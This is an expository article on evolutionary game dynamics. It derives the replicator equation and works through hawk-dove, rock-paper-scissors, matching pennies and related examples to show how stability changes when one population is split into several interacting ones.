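# Evolutionary game dynamics with several interacting populations

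## How does the replicator model work for a single population?

Evolutionary game theory is the mathematical study of how the mix of behaviours in a large group changes as successful behaviours spread. Biologists apply it to animals that inherit their behaviour, and economists apply it to people who learn or copy theirs. It takes its terms from classical game theory. A *game* is a situation in which each participant's result depends on what the others do, a *strategy* is a way a participant can behave, and a *payoff* is a number that measures how well the participant does. Classical game theory works out what a rational individual would choose, but the evolutionary version doesn't require individuals to reason. Each individual has a strategy, and strategies with high payoffs become more common.

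A *population* here means a large group whose members draw on the same set of strategies and compete or learn among themselves. The fraction of members who use a strategy is its *share*, and the list of all shares at one moment is the *state*. Payoffs depend on the state, because a strategy may do well against some opponents and badly against others, and the state in turn shifts with the payoffs. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) treats this feedback loop as the subject of the whole field. Many cases involve two or more populations, such as hosts and parasites or buyers and sellers, and some central results change in those cases, but the equation and nearly all of the terms come from the single-population case.

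### Nash equilibrium and evolutionary stability

The main concept of classical game theory is the *Nash equilibrium*, a state in which no individual could gain by switching strategy alone. It is *strict* if every switch would leave the individual worse off, which means the population uses a single strategy. In a *mixed* equilibrium several strategies are in use, and it is *interior* if every available strategy is in use. The definition doesn't specify how ordinary players would reach such a state.

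Biologists arrived at a related concept while trying to explain why animals show restraint in fights. Males of many snake species wrestle without using their fangs, and the horns of the Arabian oryx point so far backwards that two males have to kneel to fight. The accepted explanation was that such restraint benefits the species. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The logic of Animal Conflict*, looked instead for a benefit to the individual. They simulated 2,000 contests for each pairing of five strategies, with 60 points for a win and −100 for a serious injury. In a population of "hawks", which always attack with full force, a hawk averaged −19.5 points per contest, while a "mouse", which retreats as soon as its opponent turns dangerous, averaged 19.5. Selection would therefore not maintain a population made up only of hawks.

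Their name for a strategy that selection does keep in place is *evolutionarily stable strategy*, or ESS: once common, it does better than any rare alternative. Write $E(p,q)$ for the payoff to strategy $p$ against strategy $q$. Then $p$ is an ESS if, for every other strategy $q$,

- either $E(p,p) > E(q,p)$,
- or $E(p,p) = E(q,p)$ and $E(p,q) > E(q,q)$.

A rare newcomer $q$ meets almost nobody but users of $p$, so it dies out if $p$ does better than $q$ in those meetings. If the two do equally well there, $p$ must do better than $q$ in the occasional meetings with users of $q$. This second condition matters even in the original simulation. Maynard Smith and Price counted "retaliator", which fights harmlessly until its opponent escalates, as an ESS, although mice did equally well against it. But retaliators and mice also both average 29.0 against mice, so retaliator narrowly fails the exact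 definition given later in the same paper, and mice could spread by drift without selection against them.

Every ESS is a Nash equilibrium, since the definition never lets $q$ beat $p$ in a population of $p$.

### From reproduction to the replicator equation

The ESS conditions test a strategy against invaders but contain no law of motion. Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, supplied one. Let $n_i$ be the number of individuals who use strategy $i$, and $N$ the size of the whole population. Offspring inherit the parent's strategy, and the payoff $f_i$ is the rate at which each user of strategy $i$ adds new individuals, net of deaths. So $\dot n_i = f_i n_i$, where the dot stands for the rate of change over time. With $x_i = n_i/N$ for the share of strategy $i$, the population as a whole grows at the average payoff $\bar f = \sum_i x_i f_i$. The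 quotient rule then gives

$$\dot x_i = \frac{\dot n_i}{N} - \frac{n_i}{N}\cdot\frac{\dot N}{N} = x_i f_i - x_i \bar f = x_i\,(f_i - \bar f).$$

In the *replicator equation*, a strategy's share of the population grows at a proportional rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff. The resulting motion is called *replicator dynamics*. For example, if a strategy earns 2 more than the average, its share grows by about 2 percent of its current value in 0.01 units of time.

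Now let $a_{ij}$ be the payoff to strategy $i$ against strategy $j$, and let the matrix $A$ hold all these numbers. If members meet at random, a user of strategy $i$ expects $(Ax)_i = \sum_j a_{ij}x_j$, the average payoff is $x^{T}Ax$, and the equation becomes

$$\dot x_i = x_i\left[(Ax)_i - x^{T}Ax\right].$$

A strategy whose share is zero stays at zero, because its rate of change has $x_i$ as a factor. Only differences in payoff matter, because a bonus given to every strategy raises the average by the same amount and cancels. Forms of the equation appeared in population genetics and the theory of chemical networks before it was used for games. Imitation and learning can also produce it, without births or deaths.

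### Hawks and doves

The best-known example is a simpler version of the contest that Maynard Smith and Price simulated, with only hawks and peaceable "doves". Two individuals contest a resource worth 12. Two hawks fight until one of them suffers an injury that costs 18, so on average each comes away with (12 − 18)/2 = −3. A hawk takes the whole resource from a dove, and two doves get 6 each. A constant 3 on top of every payoff removes the negative number and gives the payoffs that Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, used in the laboratory:

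| Payoff to | against a hawk | against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| a hawk | 0 | 15 |
| a dove | 3 | 9 |

Let $s$ be the share of hawks. A hawk expects $15(1-s)$ and a dove expects $3s + 9(1-s) = 9 - 6s$, so the hawk's advantage is $6 - 9s$. The hawk's payoff exceeds the population average by $(1-s)$ times this advantage, and the replicator equation becomes

$$\dot s = s(1-s)(6-9s).$$

At $s = 0.5$ the share of hawks rises at a speed of 0.5 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.375 per unit of time. If it kept rising at that speed for a tenth of a unit, the share would reach 0.5375, where the speed is only 0.289. At $s = 0.9$ the speed is 0.9 × 0.1 × (−2.1) = −0.189, so the share falls. At $s = 0.01$ hawks have nearly their greatest advantage, 5.91, but the speed is only about 0.06 because there are so few of them to reproduce. From every starting share strictly between 0 and 1, the population approaches $s = 2/3$,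 where the advantage is zero.

At that point hawks and doves both earn 5. In a population of doves everyone would earn 9, so selection has not maximized the population's average payoff. For a resource of value $v$ and an injury cost $c$ larger than $v$, the share of hawks settles at $v/c$. According to *A general classification of the replication dynamics with a unique fixed point* (2026), this explains why real animal fights are restrained, since most individuals play dove when injury costs far more than the resource is worth.

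The mixture of two thirds hawk and one third dove is also an ESS. Every strategy earns 5 against it, so the rule for ties applies. Against a rival mixture that plays hawk with probability $q$, the two-thirds mixture earns more than the rival earns against itself. The difference is $(2/3-q)(6-9q) = 9(2/3-q)^2$, which is positive for every $q$ other than 2/3. The mixture can describe a population in which two thirds of the members always play hawk, or one in which every member plays hawk two thirds of the time. Taylor and Jonker use the same mathematics for both.

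Other two-strategy games need not end in coexistence. In the prisoner's dilemma, a defector earns a higher payoff than a cooperator whatever the opponent does, so defection takes over from any start that includes some defectors. In the stag hunt, a pair must cooperate to catch the stag. With the payoffs in *Evolutionary game theory* (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2009), a stag hunter earns 6 with a partner and 1 without, while a hare hunter earns 5 against a stag hunter and 2 against another hare hunter. If a share $x$ of the population hunts stag, the advantage of hunting stag is $2x - 1$, so everyone ends up hunting stag if $x$ starts above one half and hare if it starts below. The set of starting states that lead to a given outcome is its *basin of attraction*, and here the two basins meet at one half. According to Hofbauer and Sigmund, the only possibilities with two strategies are takeover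 by one strategy, coexistence, and an outcome that depends on the starting state, as in the stag hunt, apart from the trivial case in which the shares never change.

### Stability and the linear test

A *rest point* is a state at which all the speeds are zero. It is *stable* if the system stays close to it after any small disturbance, and *asymptotically stable* if the system also returns to it. The hawk share of 2/3 is asymptotically stable. The hawk shares 0 and 1 are also rest points, but they are unstable because a few hawks among doves multiply, and so do a few doves among hawks.

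The usual test replaces the equation near a rest point with a linear approximation. Writing $s = 2/3 + u$ with $u$ small gives $\dot u \approx -2u$, where the −2 is 2/3 × 1/3 × (−9). The deviation shrinks like $e^{-2t}$ and halves about every 0.35 units of time. The coefficient is +6 at $s = 0$ and +3 at $s = 1$, so small deviations grow at those rates.

With more than two strategies, a matrix replaces the single coefficient. Its entries measure how the rate of change of each strategy's share responds to a small change in any share, and its *eigenvalues* are the growth rates of disturbances in particular directions. If an eigenvalue is complex, its real part is the rate of growth or decay and its imaginary part is the rate of rotation. The rest point is asymptotically stable if all the real parts are negative and unstable if any is positive. A *saddle* has real parts of both signs, so it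 attracts along some directions and repels along others.

In the linear approximation, purely imaginary eigenvalues mean that the rest point is a *centre*, circled by closed paths. The terms that the approximation leaves out, however small, might turn these paths into slow spirals inward or outward. A University of Maryland table of the possible cases has a question mark for the nonlinear system when the linear approximation gives a centre.

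### Rock-paper-scissors

This undecided case occurs in one of the most familiar games. In standard rock-paper-scissors the winner gets 1, the loser gets −1 and a tie brings 0. Let $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ be the shares of rock, paper and scissors. Each win is somebody's loss, so the average payoff is always zero, and the replicator equation is

$$\dot x_1 = x_1(x_3-x_2),\qquad \dot x_2 = x_2(x_1-x_3),\qquad \dot x_3 = x_3(x_2-x_1).$$

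In a population of rock players, a small share of paper players grows at rate 1 and a small share of scissors players shrinks at rate 1, so the all-rock state is a saddle. The all-paper and all-scissors states are saddles for the same reason. At the only interior rest point, a third of the population plays each strategy. Its eigenvalues are $\pm i/\sqrt{3}$, which are purely imaginary, so linearization does not determine how the population behaves near it.

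A conserved quantity does settle it. The three brackets above are the proportional growth rates of the three shares, and they add up to zero, so the product $x_1x_2x_3$ never changes. The states with a given value of the product form a closed loop around the point of equal shares, and the population keeps travelling round its loop. *A Note on Evolutionary Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer, Schuster and Sigmund, 1979) gave this as a case in which every path with all strategies present is periodic. If half the population starts on rock and a quarter on each of the others, the share of rock swings between about 19 and 50 percent and the population never settles at the game's only Nash equilibrium. Over a complete loop, the logarithm of $x_1$ returns to its starting value, so $x_3 - x_2$ must average zero. The same holds for the other pairs, so each share averages exactly one third.

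The loops depend on an exact balance between winning and losing. Hofbauer and Sigmund give the general condition. When all three strategies gain the same amount from a win and lose the same amount from a loss, the outcome depends on which amount is larger. The population spirals in to equal shares if the gain is larger, and if the loss is larger it spirals outward until nearly everyone plays rock, then nearly everyone paper, then scissors, in a repeating cycle. Cycles of this general kind occur in nature, and Bauer, Broom and Alonso (2019), in *The Stabilisation of Equilibria in Evolutionary Game Dynamics through Mutation*, cite the common side-blotched lizard as an example. For symmetric games in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, *Disc Game Dynamics* (2025) transforms the replicator equation into a set of coupled oscillators whose paths keep returning close to where they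 began.

### Rest points, Nash equilibria and ESSs

Four statements connect the motion with the Nash equilibria of the game. Hofbauer and Sigmund present them as the "folk theorem" of the field:

- Every Nash equilibrium is a rest point.
- Every strict Nash equilibrium is asymptotically stable.
- Every stable rest point is a Nash equilibrium.
- If a path with all strategies present converges to a rest point, that point is a Nash equilibrium.

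None of these implications holds in reverse. A population of doves is at rest only because it contains no hawks to multiply. It is not a Nash equilibrium, since a dove that switched to hawk would earn 15 instead of 9. The even split in the stag hunt is a Nash equilibrium, but even the slightest disturbance moves the population away from it.

An ESS gives a stronger guarantee. Taylor and Jonker proved that it is asymptotically stable under a mild condition that nearly all games meet, and Hofbauer, Schuster and Sigmund removed the condition with a short argument. For an ESS $p$, form the product $V = \prod_i x_i^{p_i}$, which is largest when the state $x$ equals $p$. Along any path of the replicator equation,

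$$\dot V = V\left(p^{T}Ax - x^{T}Ax\right).$$

The bracket is the payoff to $p$ in the state $x$ minus the population's average payoff. If $p$ is an ESS, the bracket is positive at nearby states, which is an equivalent definition of an ESS, so $V$ increases until the state reaches $p$. For hawks and doves the bracket is $9(2/3-s)^2$, the same expression as in the test for ties. In rock-paper-scissors, with $p$ at equal shares, the bracket is zero, so equal shares are not an ESS. $V$ is then the cube root of the conserved product, and because it stays constant, the state moves in closed loops.

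This argument also holds when $p$ is a mixed strategy, so in a single population a mixed ESS is asymptotically stable, just as a pure one is. An interior ESS attracts every path on which all strategies are present.

With two strategies, ESS and asymptotic stability under the linear test coincide. With three, a mixture can be asymptotically stable without being an ESS, as a game in Taylor and Jonker shows. In that game, a small group of deviants can earn more on average than the stable mixture, but the group contains two types, and one earns much more than the other. The better type outgrows the other, which changes the group's composition, and the population returns to the original mixture. The deviants could keep their advantage only by sharing it among themselves, which the replicator equation does not allow.

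### What the equation assumes

Roca and colleagues make several of the assumptions explicit, and the derivation brings in others:

- The population is very large, so that chance averages out and shares move smoothly. In a small population an ESS can lose its stability.
- Members meet at random, and often enough for each strategy to earn its expected payoff. If individuals meet only their neighbours, or if selection acts after a handful of meetings, a different strategy may win.
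- Mutation is absent. Offspring copy the parent exactly, and a strategy that has died out cannot return.
- Payoffs depend only on the shares. The size of the population, the season and past events have no effect on them.
- Growth is proportional to the difference in payoff and runs continuously. A population with separate generations moves in jumps instead, and Taylor and Jonker found that it can overshoot an ESS and fail to settle there.
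- All members draw on one common set of strategies, and each strategy competes for share with all the others. A buyer, however, cannot take up a seller's strategy, and a parasite that does well displaces other parasites, not hosts.

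## How is the model extended to several populations?

A single replicator equation does not suit hosts and parasites, because host strategies do not compete with parasite strategies for a share of the same population. The two sides also earn different payoffs from the same encounter, since an infection that benefits the parasite harms the host. Both points also apply to buyers and sellers, and to firms, the regulators who inspect them and the users who buy from them.

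The extended model gives each side its own population. Members compete for share only within their own population, but their payoffs depend on what the other populations do. Bauer and colleagues cite applications to hosts and parasites, species that benefit each other, systems of institutions, and the evolution of sex ratios.

### The equations

Taylor (1979), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies with Two Types of Player*, extended the replicator equation to two populations. Biologists were then modelling conflicts between males and females over the care of a brood, without a clear definition of an ESS for two kinds of player. Let $p_i$ be the share of strategy $i$ in the first population and $q_j$ the share of strategy $j$ in the second. Their payoffs $F_i$ and $G_j$ may depend on both lists of shares, and each population has its own average, $\bar F$ or $\bar G$:

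$$\dot p_i = p_i\,(F_i - \bar F),\qquad \dot q_j = q_j\,(G_j - \bar G).$$

Each line follows from the same quotient rule as before, applied to one population at a time. Taylor's payoffs allow meetings within a population as well as between populations. Gaunersdorfer, Hofbauer and Sigmund (1989), in *The Dynamics of Asymmetric Games*, credit Schuster and Sigmund (1981) with the narrower form that became standard, in which individuals meet only members of the other population.

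The payoffs then come from a *bimatrix game*, a two-player game with one payoff table for each role. When a member of the first population uses strategy $i$ against a member of the second who uses $j$, the first earns $a_{ij}$ and the second earns $b_{ij}$. With $x$ and $y$ for the two lists of shares, the equations are

$$\dot x_i = x_i\left[(Ay)_i - x^{T}Ay\right],\qquad \dot y_j = y_j\left[(B^{T}x)_j - x^{T}By\right].$$

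Suppose that every hawk-dove contest pairs a member of one population with a member of the other, and let the hawk shares be $s$ and $r$. With the standard payoffs,

$$\dot s = s(1-s)(6-9r),\qquad \dot r = r(1-r)(6-9s).$$

In the single-population equation the last bracket was $6-9s$, so a rise in the share of hawks reduced the hawks' advantage. With two populations, that advantage depends only on the share of hawks in the other population. If the two shares start equal, they stay equal and both follow the single-population equation. If they start at $s = 0.7$ and $r = 0.6$, the hawks' advantage is 0.6 in the first population and −0.3 in the second, so the gap between the shares widens.

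For $N$ populations, let $x_{ih}$ be the share of strategy $h$ in population $i$, and let $x$ be the complete state. The *multi-population replicator equation* is

$$\dot x_{ih} = x_{ih}\left[f_{ih}(x) - \bar f_i(x)\right],\qquad \bar f_i(x) = \sum_h x_{ih}f_{ih}(x).$$

Strategy labels are specific to each population, so strategy 1 of the hosts is unrelated to strategy 1 of the parasites. The model also doesn't include the sizes of the populations.

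The possible lists of shares in one population form a *simplex*, which is a line segment for two strategies, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. The simplex has one dimension fewer than the number of strategies because the shares sum to 1. A state of the system consists of one point from each population's simplex, so the state space is the product of the simplices and has dimension $(n_1-1)+\dots+(n_N-1)$, where $n_i$ is the number of strategies in population $i$. The state space is a square for two populations with two strategies each and a cube for three such populations.

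Two populations with three strategies each already need four dimensions. A drawing of one population's triangle is of limited use because its arrows change whenever the other population's mix of strategies changes. Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues (2017) made a film to show the changing arrows in *Symmetric Decomposition of Asymmetric Games*.

### Separate populations, or one population with a plan for each role

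An animal that owns a territory today may be an intruder tomorrow, whereas a host never becomes a parasite. *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976) was an early treatment of contests in which animals can switch roles. An animal that can take either role needs a strategy that covers both, and natural selection acts on the whole strategy.

In the hawk-dove game with an owner and an intruder there are four plans. Two of them are "always hawk" and "always dove". "Bourgeois" plays hawk as owner and dove as intruder, and "paradoxical" does the reverse. If each contestant is the owner half of the time, the standard payoffs give these averages:

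| Payoff to | against always hawk | against bourgeois | against paradoxical | against always dove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always hawk | 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 15 |
| bourgeois | 1.5 | 9 | 4.5 | 12 |
| paradoxical | 1.5 | 4.5 | 9 | 12 |
| always dove | 3 | 6 | 6 | 9 |

Two bourgeois animals never fight. Each gets 15 as owner and 3 as intruder, an average of 9, compared with 5 in the mixture of hawks and doves without roles. No other plan gets more than 7.5 against bourgeois, so bourgeois is an ESS. By the same arithmetic, paradoxical is also an ESS, although the intruder always gets the territory.

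This description has three dimensions, one fewer than the number of plans, whereas separate populations of owners and intruders have two. The extra dimension records which behaviours go together in the same animal. Let $x$ be the share of animals that play hawk as owners and $y$ the share that play hawk as intruders. All three populations below have $x = y = 1/2$, yet $x$ changes at different speeds:

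| Population | Speed of $x$ |
|---|---|
| half always hawk, half always dove | 0.375 |
| a quarter on each plan | 0.1875 |
| half bourgeois, half paradoxical | 0 |

In the first population, the same animals profit from playing hawk both as owners and as intruders, so selection favours them in both roles. In the last, every animal gains in one role exactly what it forgoes in the other. The two-population equation gives the middle figure when its rate is halved to account for each animal being the owner in only half of its contests.

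The agreement in the middle case is exact and general. Always hawk and bourgeois differ only in what they do as intruders, and so do paradoxical and always dove. The ratio of always hawk to bourgeois therefore grows at the same proportional rate as the ratio of paradoxical to always dove. If $z$ stands for the shares of the plans, with the owner's move written first, it follows that

$$K = \frac{z_{HH}\,z_{DD}}{z_{HD}\,z_{DH}}$$

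never changes. When $K = 1$, an animal's behaviour as owner gives no information about its behaviour as intruder. As Hofbauer and Sigmund show, a population that starts there follows the two-population equation, apart from a constant factor in each population's speed. The set of such states is the *Wright manifold*, a name from population genetics.

The effect of other values of $K$ depends on the game. In hawk-dove contests, nearly every starting state leads to bourgeois or paradoxical whatever the value of $K$. Gaunersdorfer and colleagues found a larger difference in games where the best replies form a cycle. In these games, the population moves in closed loops when $K = 1$. When $K$ is on one side of 1, the population generally spirals in to a mixture of all four plans, and when $K$ is on the other side, it spirals outward until some plans become extremely rare.

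Gaunersdorfer and colleagues also found a reason why $K$ might approach 1 in nature. If one gene determines the behaviour of owners and another the behaviour of intruders, sexual reproduction reshuffles the two. When they added this reshuffling to the equation, $K$ tended to 1 from every state in which all plans were present. The two-population equation then describes the long run even for a single species. No similar process moves $K$ towards 1 when offspring inherit a whole plan, or when people copy a whole plan from somebody else.

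Gaunersdorfer and colleagues consider separate populations appropriate for predators and prey or for hosts and parasites, but hardly for owners and intruders or parents and offspring. Males and females are a harder case, as Taylor conceded in 1979. A male keeps his role for life, but he carries an unexpressed female strategy that he may pass on to his daughters. The strategy shares among males and among females therefore determine what happens next only if the two strategies are independent, which is again the condition $K = 1$.

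In *Evolution in Symmetric Incomplete Information Games*, Amann and Possajennikov (2004) compared the two descriptions for players of two types with two strategies. The rest points had the same stability in both descriptions when payoffs didn't depend on the opponent's type, but their stability could differ when payoffs did.

The number of plans also grows quickly with the number of roles. Ten populations with three strategies each have a 20-dimensional state space, but a single population whose members hold a plan for all ten roles has $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ strategies. In *A Geometric Embedding Approach to Multiple Games and Multiple Populations*, Boll, Cassel and colleagues (2024) proved that any multi-population replicator system is equivalent to a single-population system of joint plans in which the roles start out independent. They used this equivalence to extend results on long-run behaviour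 from one population to several.

### The standard and the adjusted equation

In his 1982 book on evolutionary games, Maynard Smith used a different version of the replicator equation, which divides each strategy's growth rate by the average payoff. It has the form

$$\dot x_i = x_i\,\frac{f_i-\bar f}{\Gamma+\bar f},$$

where $\Gamma$ is a baseline payoff that everyone receives from other sources and that keeps the denominator positive. The division arises naturally when a strategy's share of the next generation is proportional to its payoff, because the change from one generation to the next is then the excess payoff relative to the average.

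In one population, this *adjusted* equation leads to the same outcomes as the standard one. At any moment it divides the rate of change of every strategy's share by the same positive number, the average payoff, so the population follows the same path at a different speed. Two populations usually have different average payoffs, so the division slows one relative to the other and changes their joint path.

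Matching pennies shows how much this can matter. Each of two players shows one side of a coin, and the first player wins 1 from the second if the sides match and loses 1 if they differ. Let $x$ and $y$ be the shares of heads in the two populations. The standard equations are

$$\dot x = 2x(1-x)(2y-1),\qquad \dot y = -2y(1-y)(2x-1).$$

The only Nash equilibrium has both shares at one half. The product $V = x(1-x)\,y(1-y)$ is largest there and stays constant along each trajectory, because the two populations' contributions to its growth rate cancel. The state therefore circles the equilibrium in closed loops, as in rock-paper-scissors.

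Now write $m = (2x-1)(2y-1)$. The first population's average payoff is $m$ and the second's is $-m$. In the adjusted version the right-hand side for $x$ has the denominator $\Gamma + m$ and the one for $y$ has $\Gamma - m$. The contributions to the growth rate of $V$ no longer cancel:

$$\frac{\dot V}{V} = -\frac{2m}{\Gamma+m}+\frac{2m}{\Gamma-m} = \frac{4m^2}{\Gamma^2-m^2}.$$

This is positive except when one of the shares is one half, and the state just passes through such points as it circles the equilibrium. So $V$ keeps growing and the populations spiral in to the equilibrium, which is now asymptotically stable.

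At $x = y = 0.75$, for example, the first population is winning. Its share of heads is rising away from one half, while the second population's share is falling towards one half. Under the standard equations, both shares move at a speed of 0.1875. Under the adjusted equations with $\Gamma = 2$, the first moves at 0.083 and the second at 0.107. Throughout the loop, the winning population moves away from the centre and the losing one moves towards it, and the division makes the loser faster relative to the winner.

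The linear test cannot detect this difference because $m$ is a product of two small numbers near the equilibrium, so it drops out of the linear approximation. The eigenvalues are purely imaginary in both versions. The inward pull also depends on the baseline $\Gamma$, which has no effect in the standard equation. A large $\Gamma$ slows the circling roughly in proportion to $\Gamma$ but weakens the pull roughly in proportion to $\Gamma^2$.

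Maynard Smith asked which equation was right. Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2005), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics*, answered that it depends on how individuals reproduce or learn. They derived both equations as limits of random processes in very large populations. The adjusted equation results if individuals reproduce in proportion to their payoff relative to the population's average and each offspring replaces a random member. The standard equation results if a random individual compares its payoff with one other individual's and switches strategy with a probability that rises linearly with the difference.

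The pull toward the equilibrium requires dividing by the average payoff, not just comparing payoffs with it. Claussen (2007), in *Drift reversal in asymmetric coevolutionary conflicts*, found no pull when individuals respond linearly to their distance from the average. Any claim about whether the equilibrium in matching pennies attracts therefore needs evidence about how strategies spread.

### Pairwise meetings, or one player from each population

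With two populations, a meeting between them involves one member of each. With three or more, individuals from different populations may meet in pairs, or they may play a game that needs one participant from every population. In a lecture on the subject, Mertikopoulos presents the second arrangement as a basic example of multi-population matching, in which players drawn at random, one from each population, play an $N$-player game together.

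For a strategy $i$ in the first of three populations, with $y$ and $z$ for the shares in the other two, the payoffs are

$$\text{in pairs: } \sum_j a_{ij}y_j + \sum_k c_{ik}z_k,\qquad \text{in threes: } \sum_{j,k} a_{ijk}\,y_j z_k.$$

Suppose a firm pays 4 to launch a product. In the pairwise version, it earns 5 from a regulator who approves and another 5 from a user who adopts. In the joint version, it earns 10, but only if the regulator approves and the user adopts. If all regulators approve and all users adopt, the firm gains 6 in both versions. If only half of the regulators approve and half of the users adopt, a launch brings on average 2.5 + 2.5 − 4 = 1 in the pairwise version and 10 × 0.25 − 4 = −1.5 in the joint version. Launches then spread in the pairwise version but die out in the joint one.

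Pairwise payoffs are linear in the shares, which keeps the mathematics close to that of bimatrix games. They also suit networks in which some populations interact and others don't. Boll and colleagues note that the equivalent single population of joint plans plays an ordinary matrix game exactly when the payoffs are linear in this way. Joint payoffs contain products of shares, and Hofbauer and Sigmund warn that this makes some results on two-player games fail for three or more players.

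A game may also need several participants from the same population, such as two buyers and one seller. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, call a game *role-symmetric* if players in the same role have the same available strategies and the same payoff function, which depends only on how many players in each role use each strategy. An individual's payoff can then depend on the strategies used in its own population as well as in the others.

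### Splitting a bimatrix game into two symmetric games

Coupled equations are harder to analyse than single ones, so it would help to replace a two-population game with two single-population games. Tuyls and colleagues found a way to do this for the Nash equilibria. They treat the payoff table $A$ as a symmetric game that one population plays against itself, and do the same with $B^{T}$, the second player's table with rows and columns exchanged.

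The result requires both players to have the same number of strategies, and it concerns equilibria in which they use strategies with the same labels. The set of strategies with a positive share is the *support*. If $x$ and $y$ have the same support, then $(x,y)$ is a Nash equilibrium of the bimatrix game if and only if

- $y$ is a Nash equilibrium of the single-population game $A$,
- and $x$ is a Nash equilibrium of the single-population game $B^{T}$.

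Each player's payoff table determines the other player's mixture. For the first player's mixture $x$ to be a best reply to the second player's mixture $y$, every strategy in the support of $x$ must earn the highest payoff in the list $Ay$, where $A$ is the first player's table. For $y$ to be a best reply to itself in the game $A$, every strategy in the support of $y$ must earn that same highest payoff. If $x$ and $y$ have the same support, these two conditions are identical.

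Tuyls and colleagues illustrate the result with the economists' Battle of the Sexes. (Biologists use the same name for a courtship game of Richard Dawkins's, whose simplest form is matching pennies.) Two players want to spend the evening together, but the first prefers the opera and the second prefers the movies. Each cell gives the first player's payoff and then the second's:

| | Second: opera | Second: movies |
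|---|---|---|
| First: opera | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| First: movies | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

In the game $A$, matching on opera gives a payoff of 3 and matching on movies gives 2. If a share $y$ chooses opera, the two choices have equal payoffs when $3y = 2(1-y)$, so $y = 2/5$. In the game $B^{T}$, the condition is $2x = 3(1-x)$, so $x = 3/5$. Each game also has an equilibrium where everyone chooses opera and one where everyone chooses movies. The three equilibria of each game form nine pairs, but only three pairs have matching supports: both populations choose opera, both choose movies, or 3/5 of the first population and 2/5 of the second choose opera. These are exactly the equilibria of the original game.

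The support condition excludes more equilibria in the hawk-dove game between two populations. Both counterpart games are the ordinary hawk-dove game, whose only equilibrium is two thirds hawk. The two-population game also has an equilibrium with only hawks in the first population and only doves in the second, and another with the roles reversed. The method finds these two if the strategies are relabelled so that "strategy 1" means hawk in the first population and dove in the second. The first table then becomes a coordination game, with one equilibrium where everyone plays strategy 1 and another where everyone plays strategy 2.

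In general, one has to try every relabelling of one player's strategies. This finds all equilibria of non-degenerate games, in which the two supports always have the same size. If one player has fewer strategies than the other, one can add dummy strategies that always give that player a lower payoff than the original ones.

The split doesn't describe the motion. For opera and movies, the coupled equations and the two separate ones are

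$$\begin{aligned}
\text{coupled:}\quad & \dot x = x(1-x)(5y-2), & \dot y &= y(1-y)(5x-3),\\
\text{separate:}\quad & \dot x = x(1-x)(5x-3), & \dot y &= y(1-y)(5y-2).
\end{aligned}$$

Suppose the share choosing opera starts at $x = 0.55$ in the first population and $y = 0.5$ in the second. Under the separate equations, the first population ends up at the movies and the second at the opera, so everyone earns nothing. In the coupled system, $x$ rises from the start, while $y$ falls until $x$ passes 3/5 and then rises too, so both populations end up at the opera. The boundary between the two basins of attraction in the coupled system is the line $x + y = 1$, which appears in neither of the separate games.

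Tuyls and colleagues acknowledge this limit. If one population is exactly at its equilibrium mixture, the other does not change, and a single simplex describes the dynamics accurately. Away from equilibrium, both populations change and the split is no longer valid. A strict equilibrium of the coupled game is also stable in the counterpart games, but the stability of a mixed equilibrium can differ between them. In the hawk-dove game, both counterparts have a stable mixture at two thirds hawk, but two populations that start near it, with hawk shares of 0.7 and 0.6, move further apart.

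## Which outcomes are stable when each population meets only the others?

In a single population, the mixture of two thirds hawk attracts every starting state that includes both strategies. Two populations that fight only each other move away from that mixture. With hawk shares $s$ and $r$, the hawks' advantage is $6-9r$ in the first population and $6-9s$ in the second, and the linear test at $s=r=2/3$ uses the matrix

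$$\begin{pmatrix}0 & -2\\ -2 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The zeros appear because a population's own hawk share doesn't affect its hawks' advantage. The −2 is again 2/3 × 1/3 × (−9), the coefficient that made the mixture stable in one population. With two populations, it applies between them, so a surplus of hawks in one lowers the hawk share in the other.

The eigenvalues are −2 and +2, so the mixed state is a saddle. If both populations have the same surplus of hawks, both surpluses shrink at rate 2. But if the first has a surplus and the second an equal shortage, both deviations grow at rate 2, because the surplus in the first makes dove the better strategy in the second, and the shortage in the second makes hawk the better strategy in the first. In the linear approximation, a gap of 0.1 percentage points between the two populations' hawk shares widens to 10 points in about 2.3 units of time.

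The outcome far from the saddle follows from the logarithm of the ratio of hawks to doves. This logarithm changes at rate $6-9r$ in the first population and $6-9s$ in the second, so the difference between the two logarithms changes at rate $9(s-r)$. The population that starts with the larger share of hawks therefore keeps the larger share, and the difference between the logarithms keeps growing. That population ends up all hawk and the other all dove. The eigenvalues at this final state are −6 and −3, and their magnitudes equal the losses from deviating. A dove in the hawk population would earn 9 instead of 15, and a hawk in the dove population would earn 0 instead of 3.

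If the two populations are the same size, the average payoff at this outcome is 9, compared with 5 at the mixture, but one population gets 15 and the other 3. Oprea and colleagues measure the inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is zero when everybody earns the same. Their formula gives 1/3 for these payoffs.

### One population as the diagonal of two

The states of the two populations form a square, and the states with $s=r$ form its diagonal. Populations that start on the diagonal stay on it and follow the single-population equation. The mixture attracts nearby states on the diagonal but repels those off it, so it is unstable for two populations, even though it is stable for a single population, which can move only along the diagonal.

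Weibull (1995), in *Evolutionary Game Theory*, showed that the diagonal has this property in every symmetric two-player game, under both the standard and the adjusted equation. An equilibrium with the same mixture in both populations can therefore lose stability when the model changes from one population to two, but cannot gain it.

With two strategies, only games of the hawk-dove type change their outcome in this way. In the prisoner's dilemma, defection takes over in both populations. In the stag hunt, the even split is also a saddle, with eigenvalues 1/2 and −1/2, but it repels along the diagonal and was already unstable with one population. The two populations end up both hunting stag or both hunting hare, except from the rare starting points that lead to the saddle.

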